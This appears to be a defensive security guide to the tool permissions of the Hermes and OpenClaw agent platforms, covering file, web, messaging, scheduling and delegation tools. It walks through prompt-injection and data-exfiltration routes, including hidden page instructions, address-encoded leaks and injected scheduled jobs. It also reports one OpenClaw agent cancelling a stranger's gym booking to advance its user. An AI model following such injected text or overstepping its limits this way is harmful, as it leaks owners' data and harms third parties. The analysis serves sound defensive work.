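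One such file is the settings file for SSH, which can contain directives that run commands when someone connects to another computer. The file holds no keys and people edit it routinely, so Hermes doesn't block its writing tools from changing it. Instead, it requires approval for each change and refuses the change if nobody is there to answer.

Among Hermes's own start-up files, the hooks folder is the most direct case. A hook is a small program that runs when something happens in the gateway, such as a message arriving. When the gateway starts, it imports every valid hook in the folder and runs it with the gateway's privileges. Most other added code needs a list entry or an approval, but a hook only needs to be in the folder. Hermes's safe mode does not skip hooks. As of November 2026, the folder was not on the list of protected paths, and Nous Research calls it "ordinary writable state".

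Nous Research defends this as intended behaviour. It argues that the folder belongs to the operator, and that anyone who can write to Hermes's home folder could already run code by other means, such as editing the main settings file. On this view, a separate consent step for hooks would add friction without protecting anything.

The argument holds for people and ordinary programs. It is weaker for an agent that has file tools but no terminal, because that agent can write to the hooks folder but can't otherwise run code. If the operator switched off the terminal so that messages could not run commands, an unrestricted file tool would let them do so again, though with a delay. The alternative route that Nous Research mentions doesn't support the argument either, because the file tools can also write to the main settings file, although they can't read it. Protecting the hooks folder would indeed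 achieve little unless the settings file were protected too.

The safe folder can put them out of reach, provided it doesn't include Hermes's home folder. Operators have a practical reason to include it, because an agent confined to a project folder can no longer write its skills and some of its other stored state. Nous Research's instructions show how to allow both a project folder and the home folder, but an operator who copies that example also allows access to the hooks folder again.

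OpenClaw advises treating skill folders as trusted code and restricting who can change them. If a skill's instruction file changes, OpenClaw can load the new version on the agent's next turn, without a restart. The changed skill may not run anything by itself, but it puts someone else's text among the agent's standing instructions, where it lasts longer than a sentence in an invoice would.

Even a well-chosen safe folder can hold files that somebody will run. A software project, unlike a folder of recipes, contains build scripts and tests, and an agent that can edit them can change what they do the next time the owner runs them. The folder limit keeps the file tools away from the rest of the disk, but it doesn't restrict these scripts, so a developer also has to review the agent's changes before running them.

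### Counting the combinations

The number of enabled tools is a poor measure of risk. If terminal, files, code execution, browsing, scheduling and delegation are each either on or off, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. The terminal and code execution are both off in 2⁴ = 16 of them. In the other 48, at least one of the two is on, and a message can run commands as the agent's user unless a sandbox or approval prompt intervenes.

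Of the 64 settings, 16 have neither a terminal nor code execution. Eight of those 16 include file writing, so a message can't run a command immediately but can cause one to run later if the file tools can reach something that another program loads. The other 8 allow neither, and one of them has every tool off.

If an operator starts with all six tools on and removes any one of them, the agent can still run commands. Of the 15 possible pairs, only removing the terminal and code execution together takes that ability away. Starting with all six on is realistic, because Nous Research gives most messaging platforms, including Telegram and WhatsApp, the same full set of tools as its command-line program.

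The count rests on four assumptions: code execution happens on the operator's machine, the browser can't run general programs there, the scheduler only starts new agent runs, and a subagent gets no tool its parent lacks. The two running examples depart from these assumptions in different ways.

The browser assumption is false in Hermes, but the count of 48 still holds. According to Nous Research's undated page *Browser Automation*, the main browser tool, `browser_exec`, runs model-written Python on the operator's machine. If operators could enable it alone, browsing would be a third way to run commands and the count would rise to 56. Hermes offers the tool only in sessions that also have the terminal, so in the 16 settings with browsing on and the terminal off, the agent has no browser, though it can still have web search and page fetching.

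OpenClaw's `code_execution` tool runs remotely, so enabling it doesn't let a message run commands on the operator's machine. But its scheduler supports command jobs, which run a command directly instead of starting an agent run. If the model can create these jobs, enabling scheduling also lets a message run commands.

| Assumptions | Settings that can run commands | Others with file writing | Neither |
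|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs locally, scheduler only starts agent runs (Hermes's `execute_code`) | 48 | 8 | 8 |
| Code runs remotely, scheduler only starts agent runs | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Code runs remotely, scheduler can run commands | 48 | 8 | 8 |
| Code runs locally, scheduler can run commands | 56 | 4 | 4 |

The first and third rows have the same totals but cover different settings. In the third, an OpenClaw operator who has turned off the terminal and `code_execution` but kept the scheduler may still have an agent that can run commands. As of October 2026, whoever deployed the OpenClaw gateway could forbid the model to create, change or start command jobs by setting `allowCommandJobs` to false. This setting leaves ordinary scheduled agent runs available and takes effect after a restart.

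## What do browsing and outgoing messages let a message do?

Unlike file tools and a local terminal, which act on the agent's own machine, web and messaging tools connect a run to other people's computers. They can bring in text that strangers wrote, send out the operator's data and change things on websites. People often use "web access" to mean four quite different permissions: searching, fetching a page, controlling a clean browser and controlling a browser signed in to the owner's accounts.

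### Search, fetching and a clean browser

Suppose the operator asks, "When does the swimming pool open on Sunday?" A search tool sends a query to a search company and returns titles, web addresses and short extracts, one of which may contain the answer.

If none does, a fetching tool can download the pool's page. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Web fetch* describes a tool that is on by default, requests one address and converts the response to text. The tool doesn't run the page's JavaScript and can't open pages that need a login. It removes some of the text hidden from human readers, but visible text can also contain an injected instruction.

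The agent needs a browser if the pool shows its hours only after a visitor picks a date. As of July 2026, OpenClaw's default browser profile (its store of cookies, logins and settings) was separate from the owner's. The agent could use it to open tabs, click, type, take screenshots and download files. Websites treat an agent in a clean profile as an anonymous visitor, but it can still submit a contact form or sign up for an account.

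| Grant | What enters the context | What can leave | What the agent can change on a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Titles, addresses, extracts | The query | Normally nothing |
| Page fetching | The text of public pages | Anything the model puts in the address | Little, though opening some links confirms or cancels something |
| Clean browser | Pages that need scripts, screenshots, downloads | Addresses and form entries | Whatever an anonymous visitor can |
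| Signed-in browser | All of that, plus the owner's account pages | All of that, plus messages and posts in the owner's name | Whatever the owner can |

Of the four ways for data to leave, search alone is the narrowest, because the query goes to the search provider, where an attacker normally can't read it. Hermes lets operators grant search separately. In an October 2026 copy of Nous Research's toolset list, the `search` toolset contains only web search, while `web` adds page fetching. OpenClaw's `coding` profile included search and fetching but no browser in July 2026. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises operators to keep search, fetching and the browser off for agents with other tools unless they are needed.

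### A browser signed in to the owner's accounts

OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, as of September 2026, warns that the model can use every account with an open login in the browser profile it controls. It recommends a dedicated profile for the agent, with browser sync and password managers off. If someone logs in to an account through that profile, the agent can use that account too.

OpenClaw can also attach to the owner's everyday Chrome in two ways. With the `user` profile, Chrome displays a permission prompt the first time, so someone has to be at the computer. The `chrome` profile uses a browser extension and needs no such prompt, so the agent can attach when nobody is there. In July 2026 OpenClaw recommended the extension for owners who wanted to use their existing logins while writing from Telegram or WhatsApp.

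According to OpenClaw's *Chrome extension*, as of October 2026, a new automatic pairing gives the agent access to every ordinary tab in that Chrome profile except those the owner pauses. The owner can instead choose "Selected tabs", which limits the agent to one tab group. This setting hides an open bank statement from an agent ordering cat food, but in either mode the agent can open new tabs, which use the same logins as the rest of the profile. A separate profile signed in only to the pet shop would give the agent less access.

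OpenAI's browser Atlas lets its agent work either logged in to the user's accounts or logged out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended the logged-out mode for tasks that need no accounts and thought the logged-in mode most appropriate for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, discussed this advice in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) when Atlas was released. He liked the logged-out mode but objected that the logged-in mode leaves security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden.

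An agent can sometimes do things on a website that its owner isn't allowed to do. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* includes a case from August 2026 in which OpenClaw found that an Australian gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on a waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth place to third. The change happened on the gym's servers, so limits on files or commands on the user's own computer would not have undone it.

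### How a web request carries data out

A tool that only reads web pages can still send data out, because part of a web address can be free text. For example, the address of a results page can include the search words. The server that receives a request can record the whole address, so an attacker can inject an instruction for the agent to put a private detail into an address on the attacker's server and open it. The detail arrives with the request, whatever page comes back.

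Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image can also leak data, as can offering the user a link to click. An agent with no web tools could therefore leak a detail through its ordinary reply if the owner follows a link in it.

Browsing can both expose an agent to malicious instructions and let it send private data to an attacker. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in a font one pixel high. The instructions led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by having a browser subagent visit a malicious site.

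One defence is to stop the model from composing addresses. The fetching tool that Anthropic released to developers, which Willison (2025) examined in *Claude API*, opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's message or earlier search results. The model therefore can't put a private detail into a new address, which Willison considered the most protective part of the design. However, the tool accepts addresses in user messages, and many programs paste outside text into those messages.

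Anthropic also warned of some remaining risk. One source is the model's choice among existing addresses, which can carry information. If a page lists 1,024 addresses on the attacker's server, the one the agent opens conveys 10 bits. A four-digit code needs a little over 13 bits, so two such choices would be enough.

A list of permitted sites is stricter. In its documentation for a similar fetching tool, Docker calls such a list the strongest guarantee against accidental leaks. Willison agrees that it is much stronger, provided nobody can use the permitted sites to pass data on, which he says is tricky to ensure. OpenClaw's fetching tool has an `allowedHostnames` setting, but as of October 2026 the documentation described it as a way to make exceptions for particular private hosts, not as a list of the only sites the agent may visit.

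### Private addresses and blocklists

Both projects check the addresses that their web tools open, mainly to protect the operator's own network. A home router, a storage drive or a program that serves only its own computer has a private address that strangers on the internet can't reach. The agent can reach these addresses from inside the network, so instructions on a web page could get it to open the router's settings, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

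As of November 2026, Nous Research lists the destinations that Hermes blocks, including the address ranges of home and office networks, the loopback addresses a computer uses to reach itself, a range that some private-network services use, and the internal addresses where cloud servers get access keys. Hermes also refuses a request if it can't look up the address, and it checks again whenever a site redirects it. OpenClaw's fetching tool and browser also block private destinations by default.

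None of this stops data from reaching an attacker, because the attacker's server normally has a public address. Website blocklists don't help much either, since an attacker can register a new domain. They are better for keeping the agent away from known sites, such as a company's administration pages. Hermes applies one blocklist to search, fetching and the browser. In OpenClaw, blocking `*.example.com` doesn't block `example.com` itself, so the operator has to list both.

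Hermes's own table of what the private-address check covers contains three gaps under the default settings:

- The terminal can open private addresses.
- A browser on the operator's machine can open them if the terminal also runs there. Nous Research's reason is that "the browser reaches nothing the terminal can't".
- When the operator uses a browser hosted by a cloud service, Hermes opens private pages in a second browser on its own machine.

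The reasoning about the local browser is sound because Hermes's main browser tool always comes with the terminal, so blocking only one of them would achieve little. An operator who chose a hosted browser to keep browsing off the home network also has to set `browser.auto_local_for_private_urls` to false, which is easier to overlook.

Hermes blocks the cloud-key addresses in every browser set-up, but it checks for them only in the text of the model's code. It can miss an address that the code assembles while running, and it doesn't detect redirects from public pages to these addresses. Nous Research therefore recommends blocking them at the network level too. OpenClaw also warns that its browser checks are not a network firewall. A pop-up window's first request can bypass them, for example, and complete prevention requires a proxy or similar control outside the browser.

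OpenClaw's published flaws from 2026 include gaps in the checks themselves. OSV's *OpenClaw has incomplete IPv4 special-use SSRF blocking in web fetch guard* records that the fetching tool failed to block several special address ranges in versions up to 2026.2.21-2. GitLab's *GHSA-vr5g-mmx7-h897* (2026) describes page interactions that could send the browser to a new address without the normal check. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43573* (2026), attackers could also bypass the checks in versions before 2026.4.10 through actions in an existing browser session, which may hold the owner's logins.

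### Messages to other people

An ordinary reply goes back to the chat that started the run. A message tool lets the model choose the recipient, which is necessary for requests such as "Tell Anna I'll be late." As of November 2026, OpenClaw agents with this tool could by default send to other conversations and through other services, so a request on Telegram could produce a WhatsApp message. The operator could limit the tool to the current service or the current conversation.

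The default used to be stricter. According to an FAQ in Clawdbot's *docs* from before the project was renamed in January 2026, the software blocked sending from one service to another unless the operator allowed it. Someone who set up the agent then, or who follows a guide from that time, may expect a limit that no longer exists.

An injected instruction can make the agent use its message tool to send private text to an attacker or to deceive the owner's contacts. On WhatsApp, OpenClaw uses the owner's account by default, so Anna would see the message as coming from the owner. Kahadze's *OpenClaw at Work* reports a controlled test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems. In the test, a malicious web page led an OpenClaw agent to read local documents and send unauthorised messages to dummy text-message, email and social media services. This shows that such an attack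 is possible, but not how often it would work.

Confining the tool to the current conversation removes most of this risk in a private chat with the owner. But in a group, the other members still read whatever the agent posts, as they did with the home-directory listing.

OpenClaw's sample hardened configuration denies the command, file and automation tools but starts from the `messaging` tool profile. An operator who copies it protects the machine from commands but should still check whom the agent can write to.

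### The lethal trifecta

Willison's June 2025 post gives a simple test for data theft. He calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" when one agent combines them:

1. Access to private data.
2. Exposure to untrusted content.
3. A way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Reading private data, reading strangers' text and sending information out can each be harmless without the others. An agent that reads private files won't receive an attacker's instructions if it never sees a stranger's text, and an agent with no private data has none to leak. The test therefore depends on the agent's whole set of tools. Adding one tool can complete the combination, and a single tool can even provide all three abilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public bug reports that anyone may file, open private code and publish proposed changes.

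Willison's post lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of leak, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who combine tools from different makers have no company to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

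### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers stolen data but not an agent that deletes files or changes a password. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to such cases. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
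- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something such as a file, a booking or an account setting. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta allows it only under supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Willison's advice doesn't include this exception.

The Rule of Two restricts more combinations of capabilities than the trifecta does. Suppose an agent either has or lacks each of five things: untrusted input, private data, sensitive systems, outgoing communication and the ability to change state. Of the 32 possible combinations, the trifecta rules out the 4 that include untrusted input, private data and outgoing communication. The Rule of Two requires supervision for those 4 and 5 others. All 9 have untrusted input, at least one of private data and sensitive systems (3 ways), and at least one of outgoing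 communication and the ability to change state (3 ways).

Willison welcomed the wider rule in November 2025 but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with only A and C can read untrusted text and change things, so it may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

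The reply makes the rule consistent but harder to apply. To apply B, an operator now has to judge what would matter if something went wrong, rather than look up a tool in a settings menu. Ayzenberg's wording also covers only consequences for the agent's user, which leaves out the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

Hermes has one set-up that comes close to A and C without B. When another program starts a run through a webhook (an automatic web notification), the run gets search, page fetching, image analysis and a tool for asking questions, but no terminal, file access or browser. The notification may contain anything, but the run has access to little that an attacker could steal.

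### A mail-summarising agent

An agent that sends its owner a daily email summary on Telegram breaks both rules if it can read the whole inbox, open linked pages and send mail. In Willison's example, a stranger's email asks the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages to another address and then delete them. Removing one element at a time gives three very different agents.

**Without untrusted content**, the agent reads only mail from people the owner trusts, one of the options Meta gives for its imaginary Email-Bot. But the summary then omits emails from a new client or a delivery company, and a stranger's text can still reach the model if a trusted friend forwards it.

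**Without private data**, the agent has little left to summarise. Meta suggests running the agent in a test environment, which doesn't help someone with a full inbox. The owner could give the agent a separate email account that receives only newsletters. Private data can hardly be kept out of the main inbox, because it arrives there alongside untrusted text, often in the same email.

**Without a way to send data to others**, the agent still reads everything but can post only to the owner's private chat. The operator has to remove the mail-sending tool, the message tool, page fetching, the browser and the terminal, since each can send data out. The software should strip links from the summary, or the owner should avoid clicking them. The agent can no longer answer mail, but it still does the job it was set up for. Meta's version also lets it write to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a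 person has checked the draft. A malicious email can still distort the summary, but Meta considers this less serious and doesn't claim to prevent it.

The trifecta allows this last agent to delete or file mail, since no data leaves, but the Rule of Two doesn't, because deletion changes state. The stricter rule seems right here, since an injected instruction could remove a bank's warning before the owner saw it. Read-only access to the mailbox satisfies both rules.

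As of September 2026, OpenClaw recommended sending untrusted mail to a separate reader agent with restricted tools, but its Gmail integration did not set one up automatically. The integration gave each incoming email its own session, which separated the conversations but left the agent's tools unchanged. Even with a separate reader, any agent could message any other by default, so an instruction in an email could pass from the reader to an agent with terminal access. To prevent this, the operator had to list which agents could message each other or turn off messaging between agents.

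### Does a useful assistant need all three?

The obvious objection to both rules is that they forbid what people want from an assistant. Bowley thinks people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts the use of agents (*Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*). An agent that books a holiday has to read hotel websites, know the owner's personal details and make a reservation.

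Meta's reply is to narrow one property instead of removing it. Its example travel assistant reads the web and holds private details, but a person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only URLs returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. It might research freely on the internet, then lose its outgoing connection for the rest of the session before it opens anything private.

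Meta concedes that some popular uses still don't fit its approach, such as background jobs with nobody available to approve a step, and that people may confirm a warning without reading it. OpenClaw relies partly on choosing a strong model, because newer models resist injection much better. It still advises firm limits on tools wherever the operator couldn't accept the damage from a failure.

The objection is strongest against an agent that must have every power all the time. A personal agent may well need all three properties over a week, but many requests need only one or two. Permission to pay one approved shop is also far less dangerous than permission to send anything anywhere.

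It's hard to benefit from this with chat agents, because Meta's rule applies to a session and their sessions can last for weeks. After the agent has read a stranger's article, its owner would have to start a new session before asking about a tax return. Even then, anything the article had caused the agent to save in its files or memory would remain.

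## What do scheduling and delegation let a message do?

A scheduling tool lets a message start agent runs or commands later, and a delegation tool lets it start other agents now. Neither tool necessarily adds a new kind of action, but both let work continue after the owner has stopped watching. For example, if an agent schedules a job after reading a stranger's article, starting a new session clears the article from the model's context but doesn't cancel the job.

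### How one message becomes a recurring job

Suppose the owner of a Hermes agent writes on Telegram, "Every weekday at 8, send me the headlines." According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, an undated page, the model calls the scheduling tool and Hermes saves a job with a prompt and a schedule. The gateway checks for due jobs every 60 seconds. At 8 it starts a fresh agent session, gives the model the saved prompt and sends the final reply to the same chat. Nobody has to send another message, so there is no new sender to check.

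A recurring job repeats until someone removes it, and it survives updates and reboots. If the computer was off at the scheduled time, Hermes by default runs the job once when the gateway is back up. Small differences in the schedule matter because "in 30m" means once, half an hour from now, while "30m" means every half hour indefinitely.

If the owner asks for a summary of an article, an instruction injected into the article's text may lead the model to schedule a job the owner never wanted. Hermes scans the prompts of new and edited jobs and blocks those with invisible characters, attempts to open a back door through SSH, or obvious attempts to send out credentials. A plainly worded job that sends a stranger a nightly summary of new documents might match none of these patterns.

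By default, a scheduled run can't create, change or remove jobs, which prevents runaway loops. But it can have tools that the original chat lacked. Hermes takes a scheduled run's tools from the job's own list or, if the job has no list, from the operator's settings for the scheduler. So an operator who removes the terminal from Telegram but leaves it on for scheduled jobs may still let a Telegram message cause commands to run later, through a scheduled job.

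OpenClaw closes this gap for jobs that an agent creates. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, also undated, such a job can use only the tools available in the run that created it, and the agent can't add tools later. A job that the operator creates without naming any tools has no such limit.

### Reminders, scheduled agent runs and scheduled commands

People use "scheduled task" for jobs that differ greatly in power. OpenClaw has four kinds:

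| Job | What happens at the set time | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder (a "system event") | The gateway adds a text to the agent's main session | None of its own |
| Agent turn | The model starts a run and can call tools | 60 minutes |
| Command | The gateway's machine runs a fixed command, without a model | 10 minutes |
| Script | A program calls the agent's tools, without a conversation | 5 minutes and 50 tool calls |

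A reminder can wake the agent, although it doesn't call the model by itself. The agent then reads the reminder's text in its main session, along with everything already there. "Dentist at 3" is harmless, but the model might treat "Pay the dentist" as a task.

An agent turn is open to prompt injection every time it runs. The headlines job may be harmless when the owner creates it, but each morning the model reads whatever the news site contains that day. A web page can't change what a fixed command does, but whoever creates the job can choose any command that the gateway's account may run, and OpenClaw's approval rules for the agent's terminal don't apply to it. The operator therefore has to control who can create command jobs.

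OpenClaw directs operators to create command jobs from the command line or through the gateway's programming interface. Setting `allowCommandJobs` to false stops the model from creating them. As of October 2026, it also stopped the model from converting an ordinary job into a command job. OpenClaw checks both the stored job and the requested change, so the model can't get around the rule by leaving the job's type out of an edit. Blocking script jobs requires a separate setting, `cron.triggers.enabled: false`, which applies to people too.

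Hermes has script-only jobs, which run a saved script and send whatever it prints to the chat. The agent can create one even if the owner didn't ask for a script. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* explains that the tool's description includes an instruction to choose this kind of job whenever a script alone can determine the message, as with "Tell me if the disk is nearly full." The agent writes the script with its file tools and then schedules it.

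In Hermes, file writing and scheduling together can run code even with the terminal and code execution off, because a scheduled job can run a script without starting the agent. The six capabilities can be turned on or off in 64 combinations. If the scheduler could only start agent runs, a message could run commands in 48 of them. Script-only jobs add the 4 combinations that have file writing and scheduling but neither terminal nor code execution, bringing the total to 52. Even without the scheduling tool, an agent whose file tools can reach Hermes's home folder could edit the job list directly, and the gateway reads that list every minute. A safe folder that excludes the home folder blocks both routes.

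### Who can use OpenClaw's scheduler

As of September 2026, OpenClaw reserved the scheduling tool for owners, so a guest on the allowlist could ask for the headlines but couldn't schedule them for every morning. Like the per-sender tool rules, this restriction doesn't protect an owner who asks the agent to read a malicious article.

According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations* page, which postdates version 2026.9.7, a listed owner can now ask the agent from a chat app to inspect, change, run or remove any job on the gateway, whoever created it. An earlier version of the page reserved this for administrators using the browser-based control panel. The gateway issues a separate permission for each operation, valid for 60 seconds and only within the owner's run. This prevents other runs from using the owner's permissions, but an injected instruction inside the owner's run could still misuse them.

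The agent may also propose a recurring job when an owner has asked for much the same thing several times, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*. The agent states the time and task in plain words, waits for confirmation, creates the job and runs it once as a visible test. OpenClaw prompts the model to do this, so the confirmation is more useful for avoiding misunderstandings than for protecting against an injected instruction.

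OpenClaw enables the new job immediately, which seems less cautious than leaving it disabled until someone confirms it. Its reason is that a disabled job would go unnoticed, whereas the scheduler reports failures of active jobs and disables those that keep failing. Neither safeguard would catch a harmful job that runs without errors.

### What happens when nobody can approve a command

An owner who is asleep can't answer an approval prompt from a scheduled run. As of 25 November 2026, Hermes's `cron_mode` setting was `deny` by default. With this value, Hermes blocks any command in a scheduled run that matches one of its dangerous patterns, and the agent has to find another way. The setting also governs `execute_code` scripts, which Hermes accepts or refuses as a whole. The other value, `approve`, lets dangerous commands run unattended, except those the operator has forbidden and a fixed set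 of catastrophic ones, such as wiping the disk.

The default has an exception for commands the owner has permanently allowed. When an owner answers an approval prompt with "always", Hermes adds a rule to a permanent allowlist, and Nous Research confirms that scheduled runs may use that rule even under `deny`. A rule can cover a whole class of commands, so an owner who once chose "always" while clearing out a project folder may have authorised recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it, for every later job. Removing the rule may not take effect until Hermes restarts, because a running session can keep using the old list.

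Despite its name, the default also allows commands that match no dangerous pattern, including most that move files around the owner's folders. If the terminal runs inside a container, Hermes skips the check for dangerous commands.

When a scheduled agent run needs approval for a command, OpenClaw instead sends the request to the operator's connected approval screens, and the run waits for an answer. Choosing "Always allow" creates a standing permission for that automation, so later runs don't need approval. Hermes's default is safer for an owner who is rarely available, while OpenClaw's lets a legitimate job finish. In both systems, a single hurried approval can remove the check from hundreds of later runs.

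A scheduled run can also finish without notifying the owner. Both projects let the model end its reply with a marker that suppresses the message, which is useful for checks that find nothing wrong. An attacker could inject an instruction to add the same marker. Hermes always reports failed runs and still saves suppressed output to disk, so an owner who suspects something can look through the run history.

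### What a subagent inherits and loses

The parent agent might help its owner plan a trip by asking one subagent to compare train times and another to check hotel prices. According to Nous Research's undated page *Subagent Delegation*, Hermes runs up to 10 subagents at once by default.

Each Hermes subagent starts with an empty conversation. It receives a goal and some background that the parent's model writes, plus any instruction files from the project folder. When it finishes, the parent receives its summary as a new message. The parent doesn't see the pages and files the subagent read unless it opens the log.

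The subagent's separate conversation doesn't include the owner's private messages, which limits what a malicious web page can find in its context but not what the subagent can fetch. A subagent in Nous Research's Hermes inherits the parent's tool groups, and the model can't choose a different set for it. By default it also uses the parent's model provider and credentials. When the terminal runs in Docker, Hermes uses one long-lived container for the parent and all its subagents, so any file changes are shared among them.

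Hermes and OpenClaw both withhold some tools from subagents. A Hermes subagent can't ask the owner a question, write to the agent's long-term memory, send messages to other platforms, schedule jobs or open a password prompt for an administrator's command. By default, it also can't start subagents of its own. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, OpenClaw removes the scheduler, the gateway tool and several tools for contacting other conversations from every subagent. But by default, its subagents can start others, down to a depth of five.

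Two undated pages of OpenClaw's documentation conflict on whether the built-in tool removals apply to visible subagent sessions, which the owner can type in. The tool-policy page applies all of them except the removal of the message tool. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* exempts visible sessions from the built-in removals. Under both pages, the operator's own restrictions in `tools.subagents.tools` still apply, so an operator who needs to remove a tool should deny it there.

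Whether the owner still oversees a subagent's actions depends on the agent's design. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a background subagent's permission prompts appear in the main session and name the subagent, according to Anthropic's documentation. Hermes keeps some of this oversight by requiring approval for a subagent's `execute_code` script as a whole, even when someone typed the original request at the computer.

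A subagent's instructions and results can both carry an injection. A parent that has read a malicious email may copy the email's request into a subagent's goal, where it looks like an ordinary assignment. A subagent that has read a malicious page may repeat the page's request in its summary. Hermes can require the summary to fit a fixed form, such as a list of working web addresses. But if the summary still doesn't fit after one correction, Hermes passes the raw text to the parent with a warning, so the form helps organise results but isn't a security barrier.

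### When delegation adds authority

If a subagent has only tools, files and credentials that its parent already has, delegation adds no authority, because the parent could do anything the subagent can, if more slowly. Removing delegation from such an agent saves money and makes its work easier to follow, but a message can still reach the same files and accounts.

The number of agents can grow quickly even when their authority doesn't. If an operator raises Hermes's nesting limit to three levels and each agent starts three others, 3³ = 27 agents can work at the lowest level. Nous Research warns about the cost, and the owner would also have 27 logs to read.

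Delegation adds authority when the subagent can do something its parent can't. OpenClaw's `delegateToolsTo` setting is designed to allow this. In OpenClaw's example, an intake agent can't run commands or edit files but can hand work to a coding agent that can do both. Only the operator can grant this, for named agents. The grant overrides only restrictions set on the intake agent itself, so those for a particular sender or the whole installation still apply. If the operator withdraws the grant, OpenClaw refuses further actions that depend on it but doesn't reverse those already begun.

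Such an intake agent has no permission to use the terminal, but in Miller and Shapiro's terms it has the authority to cause commands to run. This arrangement makes sense if the intake agent reads requests only from colleagues. Letting a separate mail reader delegate in the same way would undo the protection it provides, because a stranger could write an email that gets the mail reader to pass a job to the coding agent.

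In Hermes, an official plugin can run subagents under other profiles, which are separate configurations on the same machine. A subagent started this way uses the other profile's credentials and terminal policy. If the everyday profile runs commands in a container and the other runs them directly on the owner's machine, delegation could let a message trigger commands outside the container. Nous Research advises listing only profiles whose keys and terminal access the owner is happy for the first agent to use.

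### Tools that change the agent itself

A message can also affect later runs by changing the agent's settings, memory or skills. This doesn't require a scheduled job, because the software loads the change the next time the agent runs.

OpenClaw had a serious flaw of this kind in its gateway tool, which let the model edit parts of the configuration. The developers protected sensitive settings with a hand-maintained list, but they did not keep the list up to date as the software gained settings. The model could change any setting missing from the list, and the changes could survive a restart. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on 5 May, records that the exposed settings affected command execution, network security, credential forwarding and the operator's policy controls.

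Only owners could start a run with this tool, but the advisory still rates the flaw as high severity. OpenClaw's security model treats the language model as untrusted, and an instruction injected into an owner's run could have led it to make the change. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a second entry for the same flaw, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Neither entry reports an actual attack.

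OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of what the model couldn't change with a short list of what it could, namely some prompt and model settings and the rules for mentions in groups. If a developer adds a setting and forgets to update the list, the model can't change that setting. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. The old list could go out of date without anything appearing to break.

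By October 2026, OpenClaw's three restricted tool profiles limited the gateway tool to updates, restarts and clean-up. Reading the configuration required an extra grant or a less restricted profile. The restricted profiles also excluded a separate tool, `openclaw`, which handled setup and repair.

Hermes's main settings file contains `cron_mode` and the other approval settings, and Nous Research notes that changes to them take effect immediately. Hermes's file tools can still change this file if they can reach it, so an injected instruction could switch off approvals before asking for a dangerous command. Hermes does require approval before its file tools change `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's character and standing instructions.

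Memory is harder to control because agents save notes as part of normal use. Suppose an agent reads a malicious invoice and, as a result, saves a note that a supplier has a new bank account. Next month the model reads the note, and nothing shows that the information came from a stranger. The note remains even if the owner deletes the invoice and starts a new session. How often such notes change an agent's later behaviour is an empirical question.

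Skills can preserve an instruction in the same way, and an agent may revise them without a request. OpenClaw reviews its skill collection weekly when `skills.workshop.autonomous.mode` is `auto`, while `propose` and `off` disable the scheduled review. As of October 2026, the `coding` profile included tools for scheduling, delegation and working on skills. So an operator who chooses that profile for its file and terminal tools also lets the agent create work that continues after the chat ends.

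### One request, three ways

Suppose the owner tells a Hermes agent on Telegram, "Sort my downloads folder and delete the old installers." The agent has file tools and a terminal on the owner's machine. It could do the work immediately, schedule it as a daily job, or delegate it to a subagent.

| | One-off action | Daily job | Delegated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One run, probably minutes | Until someone removes it, or 365 runs a year | Until the subagent finishes, with up to 250 rounds by default |
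| Oversight | The owner can answer questions and approval prompts | Nobody is present, and Hermes blocks dangerous commands unless the allowlist permits them | The owner can follow a log, but the subagent can't ask questions |
| How to stop it | Interrupt the run | Remove the job, which also stops a run in progress | Send `/stop`, since an ordinary message doesn't cancel it |
| How to undo it | Restore the files from a backup | Restore the files affected by every bad run | Use the log to find the changes, then restore the files |

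None of the commands for stopping work restores a deleted file. Hermes has a separate command that cancels a single scheduled run, but Nous Research cautions that it doesn't reverse what the run has already done. It also doesn't affect the next day's run. The `hermes pause` command holds back every scheduled job but lets current runs continue. This is useful when the owner doesn't yet know which job is at fault.

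The three versions also differ in what context the agent has. If the owner said an hour ago that the printer installer must stay, that message is still in the main agent's context. The daily job and the subagent start with fresh conversations, so they will keep the installer only if the main agent included the exception in their instructions.

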